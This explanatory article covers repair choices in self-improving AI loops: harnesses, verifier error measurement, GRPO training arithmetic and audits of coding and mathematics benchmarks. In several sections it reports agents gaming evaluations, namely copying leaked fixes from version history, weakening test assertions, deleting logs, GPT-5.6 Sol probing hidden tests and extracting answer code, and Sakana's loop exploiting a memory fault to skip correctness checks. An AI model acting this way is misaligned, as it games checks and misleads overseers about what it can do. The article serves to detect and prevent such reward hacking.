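# Fix the harness, repair the verifier or train the weights: choosing the next step in a self-improving AI loop

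## The parts of a self-improving loop and the repairs open to it

A self-improving AI loop runs an AI agent on a set of tasks, scores what the agent produces, and uses the scores to change something so that the next round goes better. The agent is a language model with tools and instructions that let it act over many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands. The change may be to an instruction, a tool, a test, or the model's weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such loops. It defines self-improvement as a system's part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means, and it finds that the evaluator's reliability is the bottleneck in every branch of the field.

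When scores are poor or stop rising, the fault can lie in the machinery that runs and scores the tasks, the check that separates success from failure, the code around the model, or the weights. The repairs differ widely in cost and in how easily an engineer can undo them, and repairing the wrong part can do harm. For example, training a model against a faulty test makes it better at passing that test.

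### One round with a coding agent

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a suitable task in which a coding agent must close a security hole that a login system has when the password field is empty. The round starts with the *evaluation harness*, the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent on them, calls the verifier and records the scores. For this task, it makes a fresh copy of the program, gives the agent the bug report and starts the run.

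The agent searches the code, edits the login function, perhaps runs some tests, and stops. The *verifier*, which can be a program, a test suite or a model, then decides whether the output counts as a success. In the login example, it consists mainly of two tests, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, also reruns a program's older tests, so a patch that fixes one thing but breaks another still fails. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is the full record of messages and actions, from its outcome, which is the state in which the agent leaves the environment. The agent may write at the end of the transcript that the login is safe, but confirming this requires checking the program itself.

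If the transcripts show, after enough runs, that the agent often stops before running any tests, the loop might add an instruction to run them. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) defines a self-improvement step as one pass in which a platform reads its own agents' transcripts, derives a change, has a verifier approve it and deploys it, with no person writing the change. The paper's platform can admit the change, reject it as worse, or refer the decision to a human with the reason. It refers the decision when nobody has measured the verifier or when no copy of the old version exists.

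Comparing old and new versions requires a *held-out set* of tasks that the loop doesn't use for training or for choosing between candidate changes. In Wang and Qi's experiment on simulated airline customer service, the change that a perfect verifier would have picked scored 20 points higher on the tasks used to pick it than on held-out ones. The gap was not statistically significant and did not recur in their retail tasks, but when any loop picks the best of several candidates on a small set of tasks, the winner's score on those tasks will tend to overstate its performance.

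### Two things called a harness

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from horse tack through software testing to AI, where it now has two meanings. The paper defines an *agent harness* as the layer of code around a model that turns it into an agent. The layer needs four parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools that can change an environment; management of the model's context at each step; and controls, such as a cap on tool calls, that apply regardless of what the model outputs. Prompts, parsing of the model's replies, retries and memory are all part of the harness, which many engineers call the scaffold.

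The evaluation harness also loops, but from one task to the next. The agent harness's loop runs within a single task, and each step depends on the result of the last. De Macedo's examples are SWE-agent, an agent harness that writes code, and SWE-bench, an evaluation harness that scores the code.

Many 2026 papers shorten "agent harness" to "harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and defines the harness as all code and configuration other than the model. Read literally, that could include the scoring code. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between harness edits and weight updates, and it does list the grader among the agent's components. The definition matters because these loops edit their own harnesses, and a loop that can edit its scoring code can raise its scores by changing that code.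 In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) put grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the agent works.

In their design, an agent can also face two kinds of test. Part of the agent harness runs test suites before the agent stops and sends failures back for another try. These tests help the agent, and the loop may rewrite them. The verifier whose verdict counts is outside the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) makes the same separation. It defines the agent as the model and harness together, and the task's own scoring function grades what they do. An engineer therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether to work on the model or the harness.

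### Verifiers and their errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts verifiers into answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a stored one; execution-based checkers, which run the output, as unit tests do; and model-based verifiers, which are language models acting as judges. Anthropic notes that code-based checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human experts are the most trusted graders but also the slowest. They often supply the *reference check*, the more trusted and usually more expensive judgement of correctness used to measure a verifier.

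A verifier can pass a wrong output, which is an *accepted error* (a false positive), or fail a correct one, which is a *rejected success* (a false negative). In the login task, a patch that recognises the exact inputs of the two tests but leaves the hole open for a password of blanks would be an accepted error. A sound patch that fails because the tests expect a particular error message would be a rejected success. The first patch is also a *shortcut*, a way of producing outputs that pass the verifier without doing the intended task. Even small changes to a verifier's settings can change its verdicts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compared two configurations of one library for checking mathematical answers and found that they differed by 26 points and disagreed on 49.9% of individual pairs.

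*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the outputs a verifier accepts into correct outputs and errors, called "hacks". The *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. *Reward hacking* means that, over time, the verifier's reward rises while true correctness falls.

Wang and Qi's airline data show how large these quantities can be. They asked a language model to judge 80 runs that a trusted check of the booking database had already sorted into 38 successes and 42 failures. The model passed 4 of the failures and rejected 8 of the successes. Of the 34 runs it accepted, 4 were therefore failures, a hacked share of about 12%.

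To sum up both kinds of error in one number, Wang and Qi define *verifier strength* as the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of the reference check. It runs from -1 to 1. With 30 rightly passed runs and 38 rightly failed ones, the calculation is

(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) ≈ 0.70,

where the four numbers under the root are the runs that the judge passed and failed and the runs that the reference passed and failed. They prefer correlation to plain accuracy because a verifier that always returns the same verdict scores exactly 0, while its accuracy can look respectable: one that failed all 80 runs would be right 42 times. The 0.70 itself is uncertain. All 12 errors came from three tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.00.

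*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses *selection error*, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counting as one half. For pairs of one success and one failure from the same 80 runs, it is about 15%, compared with 50% for a verifier that gives every output the same score. This measure suits a loop that has to choose between outputs. An *audit* takes less work and applies the reference check to a sample of outputs that the verifier accepted. It estimates the hacked share but misses rejected successes, since the sample excludes them.

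### Training on verdicts: one group of eight

Changing the weights usually means *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains the model on the results of an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier methods trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct output and zero for any other. Training then makes the rewarded outputs more probable.

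*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common algorithm for doing this. The model produces a group of outputs for the same task, and GRPO scores each output against the group's average. Older methods kept a further network in memory to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO saves that memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The score of an output is its advantage:

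advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model attempts the login task eight times and three attempts pass. Passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Training pushes the model towards the three and away from the five. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a simpler formula for the positive value, the square root of wrong over right, here √(5/3). By the same formula, a single pass among eight would get √7, about +2.65, so training pushes hardest towards rare successes, including wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. The calculation uses only the verdicts, so if one of the three passing patches merely special-cased the tests, it would receive the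 same +1.29 as the two genuine fixes.

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so the rewards produce no update. The same happens when all eight fail. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this holds even if every output in the group is unsafe, as long as the rewards are identical; only the KL term, a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, still acts. So when all eight attempts pass by the same shortcut, their rewards don't push the model away from it.

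Such silent groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if a model passes a task with probability p, a group of eight attempts is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 66% when p is 0.95. Using one small model's measured success rates on the 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. With groups of 64, the share falls to 17%. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either always or never in its 64 recorded attempts, so in this calculation those problems stay silent at any group size. A variant called DAPO discards silent groups and samples others in their place. A flat training curve may therefore mean that the tasks are badly matched to the model, rather than that the model has reached its limit.

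### What each repair changes, costs and leaves behind

| Repair | What changes | Main cost | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | Task set-up, time limits, recording of scores | Engineers' time and a rerun of old tasks | Restore the old code; scores from before and after the repair are not comparable |
| Verifier | Tests, answer matching, a judge's instructions | Reference checks on many outputs | Restore the old version; changes already chosen under it remain |
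| Agent harness | Prompts, tools, parsing, retries, memory | Trial runs for each candidate edit | Write back the old text or code |
| Weights | The model itself, or a small add-on adapter | Computing power, many outputs per task, safety checks | Reload a saved copy; without one there is no exact way back |

Repairing the evaluation harness makes the scores meaningful but doesn't improve the agent's ability. Repairing a verifier is slower than the table suggests. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop that edits a system for generating verifiers and keeps an edit only if it improves agreement with official labels on validation tasks. The loop kept an edit in four of 32 rounds. The number of accepted errors a repair removes is also not a reliable guide to its value. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two verifier patches that removed the same number of accepted errors. After training, the model's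 true accuracy was 98.7% with one patch and 90.9% with the other, while the verifier's own reward stayed above 97% in both cases.

Whether a change to the agent can be undone depends mostly on whether the old version was kept. When Wang and Qi restored a prompt from a stored copy, the agent's behaviour returned to within the ordinary variation between runs. When they had the loop write its own undo instead, all three attempts left the agent measurably different. Restoring the old prompt also doesn't reverse what the agent did while the edit was live, such as issuing a refund. The prompt edits they deployed altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while live.

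The equivalent of the stored prompt for weights is a *checkpoint*, a restorable copy of the weights or of an add-on adapter. Wang and Qi's platform can restore the previous adapter, but it still requires a human to approve every weight update because the verifier that checks those updates is a kind of learned judge that they had seen fail without any error message. They did not test weight updates experimentally, and they based the approval requirement on their definitions and their experience with the judge.

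### The rule in brief

These differences suggest an order of work. No publication named above gives the full order, but each step has a source. Later sections test the steps one at a time.

1. Make the scores valid. Anthropic's guide treats a task that fails on every one of many trials as a probable sign of a broken task, and recommends a reference solution, a known working output that must pass.
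2. Measure the verifier against a reference check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* does so before any training begins, and Wang and Qi's platform refuses unattended changes when the measurement is missing.
3. Repair the verifier if its errors are of a kind that the agent can learn to exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* supplies the reason to look at the pattern of errors as well as their number.
4. Try edits to the agent harness. The SIA system starts with these and turns to weights when progress stalls.
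5. Train weights only on a verifier that has passed, with a checkpoint saved beforehand, held-out tasks for comparison, audits of accepted outputs while training runs, and, following Wang and Qi, a person who signs off the result.

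## Finding the faulty part and fixing the evaluation harness

Reading the transcript to find out why an agent failed is less dependable than it looks. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted faulty steps in agent runs and had a language model look for them in the transcripts. The model named the planted step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

They also prove that closer reading can't remove all of this error. Suppose a tool call failed either because it timed out or because the agent gave it the wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the prior probability of a timeout. Let β be the overlap of the evidence, which is 1 if the transcript would look the same under both causes and 0 if the transcript is enough to identify the cause with certainty. Someone who only rereads the transcript will choose the wrong repair with a probability of at least λ(1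 − λ)β². With equal odds and an overlap of 0.8, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64, or 16%. Diagnosis therefore requires running experiments, which add new evidence. Three checks with an overlap of 0.5 each would reduce the lowest achievable error to at most ½ × 0.8 × 0.5³, or 5%.

### Six tests, in order

The first step is to rerun the unchanged agent. Wang and colleagues evaluated one starting harness twice on the same 108 coding tasks, averaging three runs each time, and got 33.95% and 31.79%. If an engineer had edited the harness between those evaluations, the score would have dropped two points even if the edit had no effect. Wang and Qi call such a rerun a null change. In their airline tests, rerunning the agent altered the outcome of 8% of 50 tasks, so they counted only larger effects. If the drop under investigation is no larger than the gap between reruns, there may be nothing to repair, and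 the money is better spent on more runs. The gap between reruns also understates the total uncertainty, because the tasks stay the same. For a fresh draw of 50 tasks and a pass rate near one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points.

The next check is to submit a known-good solution, which must pass. If it fails, the fault lies in the task's set-up, its limits or the verifier, and work on the agent can wait. SWE-bench has a supply of known-good solutions because each of its tasks comes from a bug that a developer has already fixed. But a pass proves only that the verifier accepts that one solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. The developer's fix contains that function, but if another working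 fix doesn't, the tests crash on import and it scores zero. Submitting a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would expose the problem.

The next check is to submit an empty or plainly wrong solution, which should fail. Every SWE-bench task includes a form of this control, since some of its tests must fail on the unrepaired code. The control matters because a broken verifier may raise no error. Wang and Qi's platform used a language model to score the diversity of training data from 0 to 1, and its operators assumed that this gate worked because it always returned a score. The prompt instructed the model to give lower scores when a few source tasks dominated the data. In the deployed setting, the gate returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, regardless of the imbalance, and it still returned 0.250 when every mention of imbalance was deleted from the prompt. Two larger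 models given identical inputs did respond to the imbalance. Wang and Qi also found that three request settings the gate relied on had never taken effect. For a coding task, a half-finished fix is a stricter control than an empty patch, because weak tests may reject the empty patch but accept the half-finished fix.

The fourth test rescores the saved outputs with a second verifier and compares the verdicts, so it needs no new runs. On Wang and Qi's 80 airline runs, the trusted check passed 48% and a language-model judge passed 43%. A third verifier, which compares the agent's actions with a stored list, passed 53% of the 72 runs to which it applied. Switching from the judge to the action check would therefore have raised the measured pass rate by about ten points with no change to the agent. The two have almost the same verifier strength, 0.70 and 0.67, but the judge mostly errs by rejecting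 good runs and the action check by accepting bad ones. The outputs on which two verifiers disagree make a short list for a person to read. Agreement is weaker evidence because both verifiers can make the same mistake. Measuring how often each is wrong requires a separate comparison with a reference check.

Running the same model in a second agent harness can help show whether a failure comes from the model or from the code around it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for each pairing of model and agent because the agent can affect the score so much. According to Shah and Kathrotia, when one model runs in several production harnesses, its main failures depend more on the harness's design than on the model family. Typical failures are stopping before testing the work and repeating a failed command. If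 the failures disappear in the second harness, the first one probably caused them. A lower score in the second harness is harder to interpret, because models differ in how they format tool calls and a harness that works well with one model may work badly with another.

The last step is to give the model many attempts at the tasks it fails. Eight straight failures are weak evidence that it can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail eight times running in about 6% of cases. After 64 straight failures, a true success rate of 5% or more is unlikely. Shah and Kathrotia blame the harness when the model finds the right fix, or solves the task on at least one retry, but other runs fail because an edit tool rejected the patch format or the shell lost its working directory. If the tools work and every attempt still produces a wrong solution, they stop editing the harness.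 These two cases leave out a model that sometimes succeeds but fails at other times with all its tools working. That model can do the task, but unreliably, so weight training has some successes to reinforce.

| Test | Result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the unchanged agent | Scores differ by as much as the effect under investigation | Nowhere yet; add runs or tasks |
| Submit a known-good solution | It fails | Task set-up, limits or verifier |
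| Submit an empty or known-bad solution | It passes | Verifier, or files and memory left over from earlier runs |
| Rescore saved outputs with a second verifier | Many verdicts differ | The verifiers; a person reads the disagreements |
| Run the same model in another agent harness | The failures disappear | The first agent harness |
| Run the same model in another agent harness | The same tasks fail in the same way | The tasks, then the model |
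| Sample many attempts | Some succeed, and tool errors spoil others | The agent harness |
| Sample many attempts | Some succeed, and the rest fail with working tools | The model's reliability |
| Sample many attempts | None succeed, although the tools work | The task once more, then the model |

When the results point to the agent harness, narrower experiments can find the faulty step. Wang and colleagues' system replays a recorded failure to check that it recurs, then removes or replaces one step and replays the rest. It also strips out steps that aren't needed to reproduce the failure, which cut the median failed run from 129 steps to 8. It counts a task as fixed only if the task passes twice. An agent with a 30% chance of passing by luck would pass twice only 9% of the time.

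### Common faults in evaluation harnesses

Many faults are bookkeeping errors. A run that crashes, times out or never submits an answer often gets a zero, and the average treats it the same as a wrong answer. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model gets no points if it submits nothing on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the harness forces the model to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The code that computes the answer has 30 seconds to run. Rules like these are fair if they are public and apply to every model. But a self-improving loop should record crashes, timeouts, refusals and wrong answers separately, or it may rewrite the agent's mathematical instructions when the agent only needed a longer time limit.

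Hardware limits have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. ZenML's summary of that work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings and found a 6-point difference between the most and the least generous. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Above that level, they helped agents solve tasks they previously couldn't, so the resource limit had become part of the task's difficulty. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, processor power and memory, then chose limits that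 didn't affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

Answers can also leak into the environment. Shah and Kathrotia describe coding agents that search a project's version history, find the human fix and copy it. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains models for it, reran the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark in a stricter harness that hid the history until scoring and blocked the network except for package downloads. Cursor reports a gap between standard and strict scores of under 1 point for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for its own Composer 2.5 and 9.1 points for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The gap is only a proxy for leakage, since blocking the network may also cut off legitimate help. But if most of it is leakage, the leak inflated some models' scores far more than others', and a loop that got better at searching the history would appear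 to be getting better at programming.

Scoring files that the agent can write to are even more dangerous. Shah and Kathrotia cite cases of agents weakening the assertions in tests and deleting execution logs. A changed checksum (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) reveals such tampering afterwards, and Shah and Kathrotia's read-only storage prevents it.

Some faults appear only after the software environment changes. OpenAI found tests in the original SWE-bench that could wrongly fail depending on the operating system or Python version. A patch that passed when the benchmark was new can therefore fail after a routine software update, so the harness needs to be retested with a known-good solution after every change to the environment.

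### Three audits of published benchmarks

Tests that reject valid solutions are technically a verifier fault, but they occur in individual tasks, so finding them requires auditing each task. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch audited three well-known benchmarks and found many defects, even though experts had worked on at least two of the benchmarks before release.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 it reported a second review, covering 138 of these 500 that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material defects in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests demanded specific implementation details, as with `get_annotation`, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description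 never requested. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so models often repair the described bug and fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, but it amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so at least part of the slowdown may have come from the tests. Leaked solutions, however, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and that appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench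 Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which frontier models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, investigator agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before consulting the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any defects there.

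Judging by the figures, models passed many of the broken tasks. If all 200 had been impossible, no score could have exceeded 72.6%. This is partly because some tests were too weak, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. Models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the prompts left out. A benchmark can therefore contain many tasks that are unfair to the agent, and its scores can still overstate what the agent can do.

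FrontierMath, which checks final answers rather than code, fared no better. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all the original problems, and a task set that a company assembles for its own loop has probably had less scrutiny.

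### One set of runs, three scores

Even when every task is sound, evaluators have to decide how to score a run in which the agent cheats. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, faced this choice in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

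METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By that definition, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

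| How METR scores a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Changing only the scoring rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Scoring the cheating runs as failures may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a change to the agent harness could alter the score just by changing how often the model cheats.

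If a loop uses scores to decide which changes to keep, it should count a cheating run as a failure, because any other rule would reward the shortcut or ignore it. The log should also mark the run as cheating, so that engineers can see how much of a change in score depends on this rule. Runs with undetected cheating will still count as successes.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a loop that wrote faster code for graphics processors. It translated operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia chips. It then generated variants, tested them for correctness and speed, and built the next round on the best ones. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, but the median across 250 tasks was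 1.34 times. They also released about 30,000 kernels and suggested others could use them to train models.

Outside analysts could not reproduce Sakana's claimed speedups. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company admitted that its loop had sometimes used a memory fault in the scoring software to skip the correctness check. It apologised, said it had strengthened the harness and promised to revise its results.

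The statement doesn't describe the mechanism in detail. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which repairs the benchmark that Sakana used, describes a fault consistent with the statement. A kernel that did nothing could pass because the checker read its output from reused memory, which could still hold a correct answer from an earlier computation. Such a kernel is also about as fast as a kernel can be, so a search that keeps the fastest accepted variants will select it over any real improvement. Submitting an empty kernel as a control would expose this fault if it ran under the same conditions as the real candidates, with the old answer still in memory.

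In Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much loopholes can inflate speedups. They ran a newer version of the loop on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The flaws included slow baseline code, outputs so small that rounding errors could swamp them, and outputs that barely changed with the input. Their replacement harness tests each kernel on varied inputs and starting states and times it in more than one way.

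### What must follow a repair

A repaired evaluation harness needs a new version number, and every score should be labeled with the version that produced it. The number has to change whenever anything that can affect a score changes: the tasks, the software in the environment, the time and memory limits, the verifier, or the rules for crashes and cheating. Scores from different versions are not comparable, even when the task names are the same.

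If the fault affected only the scoring, engineers can rescore saved outputs without running the agent again, which is a good reason to store the final state of every run along with its transcript. If the fault affected the run itself, as a tight memory limit or a leaked answer does, the agent has to run again because it produced those outputs under the wrong conditions.

The baseline, which is the agent before the candidate change, needs a new score in both cases. Suppose the old harness gave the baseline 40%, and a new candidate scores 50% after some overly strict tests are repaired. If the baseline would score 52% on the repaired tests, the candidate has made the agent slightly worse, even though comparing it with the old score shows a ten-point gain. Epoch kept the first version of FrontierMath separate from the second and rescored a selection of older models on the new one. Backlist's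 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Stable rankings help someone choose between models, but a loop that compares each round's score with the last would still record the rise as progress.

Changes that the loop accepted under the old harness must also be re-evaluated. *The AI CUDA Engineer* left an archive of kernels with unreliable verdicts, and later researchers had to sort through it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest kernel marked correct, rejected it if a reviewing program found that it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest until one survived or none remained. The comparison that followed was still imperfect because it used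 Sakana's published speedups, which were measured with older software and a different timing method. Each speedup is relative to a baseline on the same set-up, so some of the mismatch cancels out, but newer libraries can also change the baseline's speed.

The repair may itself contain a mistake, so the known-good and known-bad solutions should go through the new version before any agent does.

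## Measuring a verifier before training on it

Testing a verifier on one known-good and one known-bad solution will show whether it is broken outright, but will usually miss the errors of a verifier that is wrong on one output in ten. The reward curve doesn't help either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that what a trainer can observe while training against a verifier is, in general, not enough to detect wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Engineers therefore have to measure correctness from outside the training loop. If they do this before training, a bad result wastes only the labeling effort.

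### The labelled sample

Measuring a verifier requires a set of outputs, each judged by both the verifier and the reference check. The outputs should come from the agent that the loop is about to train, because hand-written examples may not contain its typical mistakes. They should include outputs that the verifier rejected. Whoever applies the reference check shouldn't see the verifier's verdict first.

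*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small audit of this kind. A language model had written the checking programs for a mathematical task. The researchers replaced their hand-written unit tests with human labels on real outputs. One of them, with graduate training in the relevant fields, judged 101 outputs the verifier had accepted and 76 it had rejected. The verifier was right about 99 of the accepted outputs and 74 of the rejected ones.

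Crashes and timeouts should be counted separately from rejections. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested a mathematics checker that returned a verdict on only 87.3% of a set of correct answers, but every verdict was right. Counting its crashes as rejections would lead an engineer to fix the comparison rules when the fault was in the parser. The same miscount is worse on wrong outputs, because a verifier that crashed on all of them would appear to have no accepted errors.

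### Four numbers from one table

Suppose the sample contains 100 right and 100 wrong outputs.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 90 | 15 |
| Verifier rejects | 10 | 85 |

The accepted-error rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 15/100, or 15%. The rejected-success rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 10%. Youden's index combines the two:

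1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75.

The index is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones. In RLVR, it is the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong outputs, here 0.90 and 0.15. As *Checking the Checkers* explains, subtracting the group average cancels the part of the reward that both share, so only the difference of 0.75 remains as a training signal. This assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is right.

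The Matthews correlation, which Wang and Qi use as verifier strength, is almost the same here:

(90 × 85 − 15 × 10) / √(105 × 95 × 100 × 100) ≈ 0.75.

Published error rates don't always use the same denominator. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* reports a false-accept rate of 2.0%, which is a hacked share because it divides 2 errors by the 101 accepted outputs. Dividing the same 2 errors by the 76 wrong outputs in the sample gives an accepted-error rate of 2.6%.

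If accepted and rejected outputs are sampled at different rates, the counts also need to be weighted before calculating the accepted-error rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer checks 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. The reviewer finds that 40 of the accepted outputs are wrong and 3 of the rejected outputs are right. The raw counts give an accepted-error rate of 40/(40 + 97), or 29%. But each accepted output in the sample represents three outputs and each rejected one represents seven, so the correct estimate is 120/(120 + 679), or 15%.

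### Why hard tasks need a stricter verifier

The agent in the example was right half the time. Now let the same verifier score 1,000 outputs from an agent that is right 20% of the time. It accepts 180 of the 200 right outputs and 120 of the 800 wrong ones, so 120 of 300 accepted outputs, or 40%, are wrong. If the agent is right only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 right outputs and 147 wrong ones, and the hacked share is about 89%. In general, with success rate p, accepted-error rate a and rejected-success rate r,

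hacked share = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p].

The verifier is identical in all three cases and its Youden's index stays at 0.75, but its Matthews correlation falls to 0.65 when the agent is right 20% of the time and to 0.28 at 2%. Matthews correlations are therefore comparable only if the samples had a similar mix of right and wrong outputs. Wang and Qi suggest labelling one balanced set and rescoring it every time.

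The same arithmetic limits verifiers in other fields. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that flag invented citations. When 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags raised by the best independent tool are correct. Varying the share of invented citations between 1% and 5% changed whether a tool was worth using, but hardly changed which tool ranked first.

These calculations hold the two error rates fixed, but in practice problem difficulty changes them too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models acting as verifiers recognise correct answers less often on harder problems, but it found no clear trend in how well they spot wrong ones. Verifiers miss correct answers partly because they work out their own answer and get it wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.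 With a rejected-success rate of 49%, the hacked share in the 2% case would rise from 89% to about 94%.

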